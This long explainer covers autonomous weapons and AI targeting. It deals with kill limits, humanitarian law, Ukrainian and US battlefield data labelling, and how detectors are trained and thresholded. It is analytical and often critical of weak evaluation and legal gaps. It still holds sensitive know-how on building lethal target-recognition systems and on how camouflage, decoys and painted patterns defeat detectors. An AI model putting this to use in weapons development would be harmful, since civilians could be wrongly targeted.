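# Training military AI for lethal targeting, and whether autonomous weapons should have built-in kill limits

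## How an autonomous weapon attacks, and what a kill limit would restrict

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Sea mines and some of the guns that defend warships against missiles fit that description. The newest autonomous weapons use machine learning, which produces software from examples instead of hand-written rules. A small drone with such software can search for a vehicle or a fuel tank and fly into it without anyone controlling it.

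Governments, lawyers and engineers disagree about what autonomous weapons should be allowed to do. One proposal is a kill limit, a cap set before launch on how much lethal force a weapon may use without new human authorisation. The cap could apply to the number of attacks, for instance, or to expected civilian deaths. Supporters want a limit because a software fault could otherwise recur over many attacks before anyone noticed. Opponents object that a weapon may reach its limit while the enemy is still advancing, and that a numerical cap applies equally to lawful and unlawful killings.

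### One attack, step by step

An artillery unit might launch eight loitering munitions to destroy enemy self-propelled guns hidden in woods behind the front. A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then flies into it. Armed forces call the steps that follow a "detect-to-engage" sequence, or kill chain, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper by former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

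Engineers make some choices long before an attack, when they train the weapon's recognition software. Before launch, an officer draws a box on a map, sets how long the munitions may fly, and picks the kind of target. The officer then orders the launch. In the fully autonomous version of this weapon, no human makes any decisions after that order.

Each munition flies to its box and searches it with a camera. The edges of the box and the time limit stay as the officer set them. In *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Amir (2026) reports a real case with the same division of labour, in which a Swedish drone picked and struck its own target using a map that a human had drawn.

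Next the software detects a possible object by marking a patch of the image and discarding the trees and road around it. Then it classifies the patch by matching it against a target profile, a general description of a target stored on the weapon. A target profile can be a sensor signature, such as the heat and shape of one type of vehicle, or a category that engineers have trained the software to recognise. The match produces a score, and if the score for "self-propelled gun" exceeds a threshold that people set before launch, the software treats the patch as a target.

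If several patches of the image score above the threshold at once, a ranking rule, also written in advance, selects one, such as the nearest or the one with the highest score. The munition then attacks by diving into the target, destroying itself as well. Some designs send the image to an operator, who has a few seconds to call off the dive, but nobody can call it off if the design has no radio link.

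The munition is destroyed in the attack, so another drone or a human observer has to judge whether the gun is burning or the dive hit a tractor instead. Unless an engineer wrote a rule about wrecks, one of the seven munitions still overhead may well attack the same gun again.

### Who picks the target

Small changes, such as making it remotely piloted, would put this drone in a different class of weapon. With remote piloting, an operator would watch the camera feed, find the gun and steer the drone into it. Software might hold the drone steady, but a human would search for, classify and select the target.

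Software that proposes targets to people can run at a headquarters rather than in a weapon, sifting phone records or drone video to produce a list. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes two Israeli systems of this kind: Lavender, which scores people by how likely they are to pose a threat, and Gospel, which locates and evaluates buildings, tunnels and other physical targets. Israel maintains that a human approves every strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, excludes such tools from its definition of an autonomous weapon. That classification seems right because a person stands between the list and the strike, but Wood and colleagues warn that the person may still leave the hard part of the judgement to the software.

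A drone can also finish an attack on a target that a human has chosen. The operator marks the target on a screen, and the software locks on and steers the drone the rest of the way, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Ukrainian firms sell modules for this purpose. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Russia and Ukraine had until recently used machine vision on a large scale only in this way.

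Weapons that select the target themselves have already killed people. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), relaying a New Scientist report, describes a test two years earlier in which ten quadcopters from a Ukrainian manufacturer flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. The manufacturer, which is the source for this account, says two Russian soldiers died.

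There is more evidence about a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, when drones struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Operators had programmed the flight to the station, but Ukrainian investigators believe that onboard software selected the target near the end of the flight. Meduza reports that the drones carried cameras and small computers but no antennas, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that the developers had reportedly trained the system to recognise propane tanks, and that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded short of its target. All of this comes from one side in the war, but the examiners did find code on the computer that showed which kinds of object the drone was to attack.

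The line between finishing an attack and selecting a target is less clear than these cases suggest. The American CBU-105 bomb, which US forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 submunitions over a group of vehicles, and each uses its own sensors to find and attack one vehicle. The US Department of Defense classifies the weapon as semi-autonomous because a human chose the group, while the ICRC classifies sensor-fused munitions such as these as autonomous. I think the ICRC is right, and most readers would probably agree, because no human selects the individual vehicles. But Work, writing for CNAS, makes the fair practical point that supervising every submunition would take 40 operators, each with seconds to act.

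Wood and colleagues describe a further degree, full mission autonomy, in which software receives a broad goal and also plans the attack. Companies are developing it mainly for aircraft that would fly alongside piloted fighters.

### What machine learning changed

Autonomy in weapons began before AI. The Mk-24 torpedo, nicknamed Fido, first saw combat in May 1943. An aircraft dropped it into the sea, and it used underwater microphones to steer towards the noise of a German submarine. Aircrews chose the submarine, and Fido only completed the attack. The American CAPTOR mine of 1979 also selected the target. Anchored in deep water, it filtered out surface ships, listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo at one without human approval.

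Engineers wrote the target profiles for autonomous search weapons by hand, as a library of approved signatures, and a weapon did not attack unless it found a match. One loitering weapon, LOCAAS, could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack whatever matched its library. It passed its tests, but according to CNAS, the Pentagon never fielded it, because its leaders still judged the risk of striking the wrong thing too high, especially in wider or longer searches.

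A weapon can recognise a submarine by its distinctive noise and a radar by its pulse. A lorry under a tree, seen through a cheap camera, has no such signature. Engineers cannot list every way it might look, so they use machine learning to build the target profile from examples.

The software is a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. People collect pictures and label each one as "gun", "lorry", "tractor" or "nothing of interest". During training, the model gives each picture a score for every label, and a program measures how far the scores are from the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this many times over the whole collection. The trained model can then score pictures nobody has labelled. Only testing can establish how many of the objects that score 0.9 for "gun" are guns, because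 the proportion may not be nine in ten.

The size of a training set is a poor guide to its quality. The Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile made by the South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace, uses an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that these amount to between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of video, and they doubt that this is enough for a weapon that will probably kill people. Whether it is enough depends on how varied the frames are, since two successive frames of the same tank contain almost the same information.

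Somebody must then set the confidence threshold, the score above which a model's detection is treated as a target. The threshold affects both precision, the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall, the share of the real targets present that the model detects. In an invented example, an area holds 100 guns and the model reports 80 detections, of which 60 are guns and 20 are tractors. Precision is 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent, and recall is 60 out of 100, or 60 per cent. With a higher threshold, the model might report only 40 detections, 38 of them guns, which would raise precision to 95 per cent but lower recall to 38 per cent.

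Precision also depends on the mix of objects in the area where the weapon flies. Suppose the same model, at the lower threshold, searches an area with just as many tractors but only five guns. It will find about three of the guns and still mistake 20 tractors for guns, so precision falls from 75 per cent to 13 per cent. A commander can therefore learn little from a single precision figure in a test report without knowing the mix of objects in the test.

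Engineers also lose the ability to see why a weapon attacked, because they can read a hand-written library but can't interpret millions of weights in the same way. The ICRC argues that using a weapon amounts to "blind firing" if users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do. It worries most about software that keeps changing after launch.

### The law each attack must meet

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. It binds the people who use a weapon, whatever the weapon's software does. Three of its rules matter most here.

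Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are also protected. The status of a person or object can change quickly. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for states discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before the strike. This problem arises much less with a tank, which is why the ICRC wants states to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature.

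Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must make this comparison before the attack, and the rule sets no numerical limit. The result can differ for two identical guns if one of them stands beside a school.

Under the rule of precautions in attack, people must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that minimize civilian harm, and call off or halt an attack once they learn that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The duty to cancel is difficult to meet with a drone that has no radio link, because its operators cannot call it back.

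All three rules apply to an "attack", and lawyers disagree about whether a weapon that can strike several times carries out one attack or many. The ICRC counts each selection and engagement of a person or object as an attack, however many shots it takes, and holds that the attack starts when a human activates the weapon. On this view, the officer with the eight munitions must judge, before launch, every strike they might make anywhere in the box. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict constraints, and it names a limit on the number of strikes in a single operation as one of them. The Geneva experts' negotiating draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), includes the number of engagements in a similar list.

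### Where a kill limit would act

An engagement is one attack on one selected target, however many shots or deaths it involves. If the eight munitions share a limit of three engagements, then after the third dive the other five may circle or fly home, but they may not attack until a human makes a new decision to let them continue, called re-authorisation. American policy has included a similar rule since 2012. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy, as CNAS quotes it, required weapons to be designed to finish an engagement within the time the commander intended, or else stop or "seek additional human operator input before continuing the engagement".

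A confidence threshold screens each detection separately, so it can't stop a mistake that the model consistently makes with high confidence. A kill limit reduces the harm from such mistakes by capping the total number of dives. In the area with five guns, where 20 of the 23 detections are tractors, eight dives at different detections would hit about seven tractors. A limit of three would reduce that to between two and three. In the area with 100 guns, eight dives would hit two tractors on average, so the limit would spare roughly one tractor but leave nearly four guns standing that the unit could have destroyed. The limit therefore helps most when the model performs worse in the field than its testers expected, which is also when the officer is least likely to know that the limit is needed.

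A munition that destroys itself can attack only once, so in that sense it has a built-in limit of one attack. The drone at Zaporizhzhia was such a weapon, and it killed three people even though it never reached the propane tanks.

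## Collecting and labelling battlefield data

A recognition model learns from labelled pictures, so armed forces that want one must collect the pictures and find people to label them. Ukraine has probably published more about this work than any other country at war. Most of the detail comes from its defence ministry, which wants allies to sign up for the data, so its figures deserve some caution.

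### From the camera to the training set

Suppose a Ukrainian quadcopter films a Russian armoured vehicle beside a row of trees. Its daylight or infrared camera takes at least 30 still pictures, or frames, every second.

The video enters DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system, which combines drone video, satellite pictures, sensor readings and troops' reports into one digital map. According to Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, the military technology group Aerorozvidka first developed DELTA in 2015, and Ukraine's forces had adopted it at every level by August 2025. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the incoming data at tens of terabytes a day.

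A streaming tool called Vezha lets several operators watch a quadcopter's video at once. They log what they see, such as a tank's position or a destroyed vehicle, and attach a screenshot. Because there is far more video than people can watch, software ranks the streams by how much is happening in them and puts those showing empty fields last.

If another drone then attacks the vehicle, its crew uploads a video of the strike. Specialists at Brave1, a state programme that connects soldiers with weapons developers, check the video with some help from AI. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they review each hit before awarding the unit points, which it can exchange for new drones and other equipment. The ministry counted about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October. The October total is roughly one hit every ten seconds, which leaves little time for each review unless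 the team is very large. Even a verified hit may not have destroyed the vehicle.

To label a frame, a person typically draws a box around the vehicle and picks its type from a list. The ministry did not have enough staff for this, so volunteers and private companies did part of it. To keep their work consistent, the Avengers team, a volunteer group that later became part of the ministry's DELTA project, wrote common standards. CSIS says these covered image resolution, season and metadata (information stored with a picture, such as its location).

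The team also built models to help with the labelling. Typically, software proposes the boxes and a person corrects them. This saves a lot of time, but a person who receives a frame with three boxes already drawn may not look hard for a fourth vehicle. If the fourth vehicle has no box, training pushes the model to treat it as background.

The Avengers team keeps some frames out of training and uses them as a validation set to measure how well a model handles pictures it has not seen. For a model that detects a particular Russian tank, this set includes the tank in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind an anti-drone net.

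*Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the ministry anonymises the data and delays its release to outside developers, so as not to endanger troops who are still fighting. The ministry has not explained what it removes. Coordinates and unit names are likely candidates, but it can't remove everything about the flight, because CSIS reports that a drone manufacturer can ask for footage from a particular altitude or type of camera to match its own product.

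### Avengers AI Labs and the Brave1 Dataroom

The labelled frame joins the dataset behind Avengers AI Labs, the ministry's platform for training models. The dataset contains more than 5 million frames, most of them from DELTA. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said the data came from tens of thousands of combat flights. That suggests roughly 50 to 500 frames per flight, which would make the sample far more varied than 46 hours of continuous video from a few drones, the equivalent of 5 million frames at 30 frames a second.

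According to United24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, companies send their training code to the secure platform without receiving the footage, and can then use the resulting model in their own products. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes two common uses. In one, the drone only finishes an attack on a target that an operator has picked. In the other, it enters an assigned area, detects a target on its own and acts "in accordance with the mission logic", which makes it an autonomous weapon if that logic includes attacking.

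The ministry says in the same announcement that its own detection system, which it trained on this dataset, processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time. The 70 per cent figure is a claim about recall. The ministry published neither its method nor a matching figure for precision, so outsiders cannot tell how many detections were false. The recall figure is also hard to interpret because it depends on knowing how many targets were present. If the ministry compared the software with what human analysts found, a well-hidden gun that both missed would not lower the score.

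Ukraine announced in March 2026 that allies could train AI models on its battlefield data. Foreign governments and companies had asked for access because models need such data to recognise how people and machines look and behave in battle (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). Germany signed a data agreement in April (Antoniuk, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, 2026). Britain signed the first foreign agreement on Avengers Labs on 24 August, and in September its defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses. Averre reports that 92 applied and 12 were accepted. Denmark joined in November.

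RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform* reports that more than 30 Ukrainian companies were already using the platform by September, and that three developments tested there had reached the battlefield. The admission rules listed by the ministry restrict which companies may use the data, based on ties to Russia, sanctions, and business in occupied territory, but do not address what those companies may build with it. The first British project, described in the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, will use buried fibre-optic cables and Ukrainian data to detect "protestors and hostile actors" at a military site.

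British firms cannot download the dataset. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026) says partners work with models "without direct access to the dataset itself". Restricting access protects Ukrainian soldiers but makes the labels harder to check. A developer who can't see the frames can count how often a model disagrees with the labels, but can't easily tell which is wrong.

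Ritters (2026) says in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, a Deutsche Welle film, that allies have direct access to more than two million hours of footage. The ministry's statements contradict the claim of direct access, and the number may belong to another archive. OCHI, a non-profit system that gathers video from over 15,000 drone crews, gave Reuters the same figure in December 2024, in a report that RNZ (2024) carried.

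Ukraine runs a second platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, launched in January 2026 on software from the American company Palantir. The Dataroom started with daylight and thermal pictures of aircraft, especially the Shahed-type attack drones that Russia sends in large numbers. Developers use these pictures to train interceptor drones. Only Ukrainian companies could get access, "primarily due to the sensitivity of the information" (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). By June more than 100 had access, and the pictures varied by weather, time of day and type of sensor, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

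Labelling is much easier in the Dataroom's case. A Shahed has no crew and no civilian use, and little else in the sky looks like one. A mistake can still kill people if the interceptor hits another aircraft or falls on a town, but the annotator does not have to judge whether the target is surrendering.

### Labelling in the United States and elsewhere

In April 2017 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven to find objects in drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. Analysts had been watching the video by eye and could not keep up. In his memo, Work told the project team to organise a labelling effort as well as acquire algorithms. That December, Gregory Allen reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that people had labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets, and that the team hoped to have a million by the end of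 January.

Some of the people who labelled the data did not know what it was for. Google was a contractor on Maven until its employees protested, and The Intercept reported in 2019 that the company had used Figure Eight, a firm that paid online workers small sums to identify objects in pictures. Such workers can draw a box around a car, but they are less likely to know a missile launcher from a crane lorry, and they can't ask about a doubtful case if nobody has told them the purpose.

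The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial pictures for the US government, later took over Maven's imagery work. It now buys labelling on a much larger scale, through a contract worth up to $708 million with Enabled Intelligence, a company in Virginia. (The Maven Smart System, which staff use to propose targets, is a separate product that grew out of the same project.)

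In June, Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that Enabled Intelligence would also train models on 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone video, for purposes that include autonomous targeting by drone swarms. The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, listed a wider range of uses, from intelligence to delivering supplies, according to United24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation*.

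At 30 frames a second, 500,000 hours of footage contains 54 billion frames, too many to label by hand. Taking one frame every ten seconds would still leave 180 million, 36 times the size of the Avengers dataset. The company will have to choose a small part of the footage, or have software do most of the labelling and people check samples.

Much less is public about other countries. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, notes that Russia also has plenty of battlefield data. The drones at Zaporizhzhia carried code for recognising particular objects, but Russia has published nothing comparable about who labels its footage or how. China has less battlefield data, since its forces have not fought a major war since 1979. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, who reviewed Chinese-language military journals in 2024, found that Chinese defence experts worried about collecting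 and managing enough military data.

The best-known evidence about Israel's labelling concerns Lavender, a system that scores people as possible threats. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that the team behind it had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely in training. A source who worked with the team said the examples included civil defence workers. If that is right, the system could match its training labels perfectly and still pick out people whom the law protects.

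### What the labels leave out

The label for an armoured vehicle gives its type and position in the frame, and the strike review adds that a drone hit it. Neither records whether the attack was lawful or why.

It is usually obvious why a crew would target a tank. But Averre's list of things that Ukrainian drones hit also includes lorries, motorcycles and boats, which civilians use too. A crew might have watched a motorcycle for an hour and seen it carry ammunition to a trench. If a frame of that motorcycle goes into a training set labelled as a target, it does not include what the crew saw during that hour, so training pushes the model towards treating motorcycles in general as targets.

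People are even harder to label. The ministry's published categories for Avengers Labs are tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets. The full list may well be longer, but the published one has no category for civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers. An annotator who sees a man in uniform with his hands raised could correctly label him "infantry". A single frame may not show whether he is surrendering or climbing out of a trench, because the difference only appears over several seconds.

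In ordinary training, anything without a label counts as background. A model trained without civilian labels may therefore be less likely to aim at civilians, but it also has no basis for holding fire when a family is standing next to a tank. A weapon can enforce a limit on its number of attacks without recognising civilians, but a limit on expected civilian deaths requires an estimate of how many civilians are present, which such a model can't provide.

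Adding the missing labels would help only if the dataset contains images of the relevant behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that one frame in 10,000 shows a soldier surrendering. A set of 5 million frames would then contain 500 such frames. If they all came from one video, they would amount to about 17 seconds of footage of one man, and a model trained on them might associate surrender with the colour of the field he was standing in.

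The way footage reaches DELTA probably makes such cases rarer. Crews earn points for verified hits, so they have much more reason to upload a successful strike than an approach they broke off when somebody walked into view. A model would need examples of those abandoned approaches to learn when not to strike. Many civilians have also fled the front, so footage from there shows few of them compared with the towns behind it.

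Even good labels lose value when the fighting changes. In 2022, the Avengers team trained its first models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads, where Russian columns were driving towards Kyiv. Then the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, the columns disappeared, and CSIS reports that both the footage and the models became less useful. The team had to start again with drone video, in which objects appear at different sizes and from different angles. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used.

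For Denmark and Britain, the usefulness of Ukrainian footage would depend on where they were fighting. It should be a fair guide to Russian vehicles in the Baltic states, where the equipment and much of the countryside would be similar, but a worse guide to a war in a desert or among islands. Russia and Ukraine also both use Soviet-designed tanks, so the label "T-72" does not identify the side. An army whose allies drive the same tank as the enemy needs some other way to tell them apart.

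Models need new data when new equipment appears, and how fast an army can collect it depends on the sensor. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects drones and missiles, needs about a week to record enough of a new drone's sound for training, according to CSIS. Its engineers then update every station remotely. Collecting enough images of a vehicle under a net probably takes longer, because the vehicle's appearance changes with the angle, the season and anything the crew has welded onto it.

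### Synthetic images

Engineers can fill some gaps with synthetic (computer-generated) images. In the older method, they build a three-dimensional model of a vehicle, place it in a virtual landscape, and produce thousands of pictures with different light, weather and camera heights. The program records the vehicle's exact position in every picture, so it can label the pictures automatically. Newer generative models can produce a picture from a written description, or add snow to a photograph taken in summer.

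Synthetic images are most useful for things that are rare or that nobody has filmed yet. An army could prepare for a vehicle it has seen only at a parade. It could also produce large numbers of pictures of wounded and surrendering soldiers, or of children beside a military lorry, without waiting for anyone to be in danger.

A public experiment with satellite images gives some idea of how much synthetic images can help. In *RarePlanes* (2020), Jacob Shermeyer and colleagues combined 253 real satellite scenes, in which people had marked 14,700 aircraft, with 50,000 synthetic images containing about 630,000. Models trained only on synthetic images did worse on real ones than models trained on real images, but adding a small share of real images made up most of the difference. Aircraft on a runway are an easy case, though, because they are rigid and in the open, and nobody is trying to hide them.

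Drone footage from a war is messier than synthetic images. Jamming breaks up the picture, cheap cameras blur it, and smoke or mud covers part of the target. If the synthetic images are too clean, a model may depend on details that real video does not contain. Designers can also draw only the situations they think of. In 2021 few would have put a home-made metal cage on top of a tank, but Russian crews were soon fitting such cages in large numbers. Generative models avoid some of this design work but depend on their training images, so they are likely to be weakest on the rare scenes that the real data lacks.

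Surrender is the hardest of these scenes to simulate, partly because artists have few recordings to work from. They can easily draw raised hands and a white cloth, but real soldiers may crawl, freeze, drop a rifle behind them or follow the drone with their hands at their sides. A model could therefore score well on synthetic surrenders but fail on real ones, so anyone testing it would still need real footage.

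## Training models to recognise targets in images

The recognition software in a weapon is usually an object detector, a model that takes a picture and returns a list of boxes, each with a category and a score. Engineers usually start with a detector already trained on hundreds of thousands of everyday photographs and continue training it on labelled military pictures.

### How a detector learns

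Suppose an annotator has drawn a box around a tank in a training picture. The detector proposes its own boxes, and a program scores each one by dividing the area it shares with the annotator's box by the total area the two boxes cover together. Scores range from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A box of the right size that sits half its width too far to the left scores a third.

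A formula called the loss function then turns the detector's mistakes into a single number. In simplified form:

loss = category error + (λ × box error)

A common choice for the category error is −ln(p), where p is the model's score for the correct label. If the correct label is "tank" and its score is 0.2, the error is 1.61. At a score of 0.9, the error is 0.11. The engineers choose λ, which sets how much a badly placed box matters compared with a wrong category. The program calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and uses the result to adjust that weight.

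In its standard form, this loss function treats all wrong categories alike. The penalty for mistaking an ambulance for an armoured vehicle is no greater than for mistaking a tractor for one. Engineers can increase the penalty for some mistakes, but somebody has to decide how much worse it is to hit an ambulance than a tractor.

A model with millions of weights can partly memorise its training images, so engineers need to hold back whole videos for testing. If they split a video's frames between the training and test sets, nearly identical images end up in both, and the model gets a high score for memorising them.

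Researchers usually report the result as average precision. They lower the confidence threshold step by step, note the precision at each level of recall, and average those values. If there are several categories, they then average the scores across categories. Strict versions also require the predicted boxes to fit the objects closely. A perfect detector scores 100, but a score of 57 does not mean that a model found 57 per cent of the targets.

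### When targets are rare

A detector can score well in tests and still perform poorly in an area where almost everything is civilian. Imagine an area with 1,000 objects, of which 20 are military vehicles and 980 are civilian objects such as cars, tractors and sheds. The detector has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, which means that it wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilian objects.

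The detector flags 18 of the 20 vehicles. It also flags 2 per cent of the 980 other objects, which is about 20. Its precision is therefore 18 out of roughly 38, or about 48 per cent, meaning that more than half of the objects it flags are not vehicles. The detector still classifies about 98 per cent of all the objects correctly, so its manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 98 per cent accurate.

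Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. Finding more of the real targets would barely improve precision, which would reach only about 51 per cent even with perfect recall. Halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 65 per cent, because most of the errors are the 980 objects wrongly flagged as targets.

A drone's camera captures each object in many frames, so a designer might require several detections in a row before an attack. This removes some random errors. But a shed that looks like a lorry in one frame will probably look like a lorry in the next, so ten detections of the same shed are much weaker evidence than ten independent detections would be.

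### Choosing the threshold

Moving the confidence threshold changes these numbers without retraining. The middle row of this table is the example above, and the other two rows are invented to show the typical pattern.

| Threshold | Vehicles found | Vehicles missed | Other objects flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 1 | 59 | 24% |
| Middle | 18 | 2 | 20 | 48% |
| High | 14 | 6 | 5 | 74% |

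At the high threshold, the model wrongly flags about 15 fewer objects than at the middle threshold but misses four more vehicles. If the weapon attacks everything the model flags, an army that stays at the middle threshold accepts nearly four wrong attacks for each extra vehicle it destroys.

Engineers can measure how a detection threshold trades false alarms against missed targets, but they can't calculate which threshold is right. That depends on whether the objects mistaken for targets are empty sheds or full buses, and whether the missed vehicle is a parked lorry or a launcher about to fire at a town. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how much harm is acceptable, and the answer may differ from one area to the next. If a manufacturer ships a weapon with a fixed threshold, an engineer has made that decision for everywhere the weapon is later used.

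### Unfamiliar scenes and camouflage

All these calculations assume that the error rates measured in testing hold in the field. Two tests published in 2026 give some idea of how much those rates can change.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested ready-made detectors on military footage that no public model could have been trained on. The 3,316 frames came from 80 videos, some filmed from the air at a French military site and others from the ground in Norway, partly in snow. They contained about 5,400 labelled people and 5,300 labelled vehicles. The best model achieved an average precision of nearly 30 per cent.

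That score is low, even though the task was much easier than the one a weapon would have to perform. The researchers put tanks, vans and cars into a single "vehicle" category, so no model had to tell a military vehicle from a civilian one. They also retrained the models on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities. This improved the results on images taken from the air but worsened them on images taken from the ground, and the researchers concluded that developers still need military images.

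A detector trained on the right vehicles can still perform poorly if the enemy changes how they look. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. It scored 86.6 on new pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Branches and other foliage lowered the score most, to 54.1, followed by netting, to 60.4. Adding computer-generated camouflage to the training pictures raised the overall score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, still well below the 86.6 for uncamouflaged ones.

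The test was small, using one detector and 303 web pictures of camouflaged vehicles. Most were ground-level close-ups in which the vehicles were easy to see, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. That matters in battle, because the types included the Russian T-90 and the German Leopard 2. However, all 15 types were military, so the scores don't measure how often the detector would mistake a civilian lorry for a howitzer. Vehicles would probably be harder to identify from a drone.

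Both results are examples of distribution shift. One cause is that training rewards any pattern that goes with the right label, even an accidental one. If most of the tanks in a training set stand in mud, mud will raise the score for "tank". Stein and colleagues describe such patterns as visual shortcuts, which stop working when the scene changes. A higher threshold may not help, because models often give high scores to things unlike anything in their training data. An enemy can also exploit these weaknesses. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes several painted patterns that researchers designed to hide vehicles from detectors.

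### Decoys

Camouflage mostly causes recognition software to miss targets, while decoys can make it identify the wrong ones. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. CSIS, which relied heavily on interviews with officers and manufacturers, reports that decoys confuse recognition software, but also that AI can pick out decoys that fool the human eye. Each finding may be true of different decoys. For instance, a heat camera should expose a cold rubber tank but not one with a heater inside.

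Suppose the enemy adds 20 decoys to the area with 1,000 objects, and the detector flags them as often as real vehicles. At the middle threshold it now flags 18 vehicles, 18 decoys and 20 other objects, and precision falls from 48 to 32 per cent. Raising the threshold removes sheds and tractors from the list, but it removes real vehicles and decoys at the same rate, so no threshold can be expected to raise precision above 50 per cent.

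Recognition software can also mistake a wreck for a working target. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a Ukrainian pilot who flies the HX-2, a strike drone from the German company Helsing, says its software can identify targets by itself but cannot tell whether one has already been destroyed. Hitting a wreck or a decoy usually wastes a munition without harming civilians, but it can harm them if the enemy has placed the target next to a house.

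### Why a rifle or a uniform is not enough

People are harder to detect than vehicles, mainly because they are smaller. Liezenga and colleagues found that every model they tested struggled with small objects seen from the air. If each pixel covers ten centimetres of ground, a seven-metre tank is 70 pixels long, but a standing person seen from above is only about five pixels across, which is too few to show whether they are holding a rifle or a rake.

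A sharper camera would help a model recognise a rifle, but carrying one does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Police officers, guards and farmers carry guns, and civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Military medics may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients without losing their protection. A uniform isn't enough either, because a soldier left unconscious by wounds or sickness may not be attacked. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt.

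Suppose 50 people in a village carry rifles, of whom 30 are fighters and 20 are police, guards and farmers. A detector that recognised rifles perfectly would flag all 50, so its precision at finding fighters would be 60 per cent. Training it on more pictures of rifles could not improve that figure, because it already makes no mistakes about rifles. To identify the fighters, it would also need information about what each person has been doing, for whom, and whether they are still doing it.

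The surroundings can provide some of that information. On a stretch of front that civilians left long ago, nearly everyone with a rifle and a uniform will be a combatant, although some will be wounded or trying to surrender. A commander who knows this may have good reason to treat the detector's output as strong evidence. That reason depends on knowledge of the place, so it no longer applies if the weapon drifts into a village.

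### Running the model on a drone

A model at a headquarters can run on large computers, but a cheap drone has only a small chip and a battery that also powers the propellers, so engineers have to shrink the model. They can use fewer weights, store each weight with fewer digits, or train the model to recognise fewer categories. Shrinking a model usually reduces its accuracy. Liezenga and colleagues found that larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

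Detection speed also matters. Ukraine's Avengers system took 2.2 seconds to detect an object in a video stream, according to 2025 defence ministry figures reported in United24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*. A drone diving at 100 kilometres an hour would cover about 60 metres in that time.

Models trained for narrow tasks are easier to run on a drone. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American think tank, gives the example of terminal guidance, which steers a weapon through the last part of its flight and needs little processing power or memory. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers preferred small models trained on small datasets, partly because developers can retrain and replace these quickly when the enemy adopts a new disguise.

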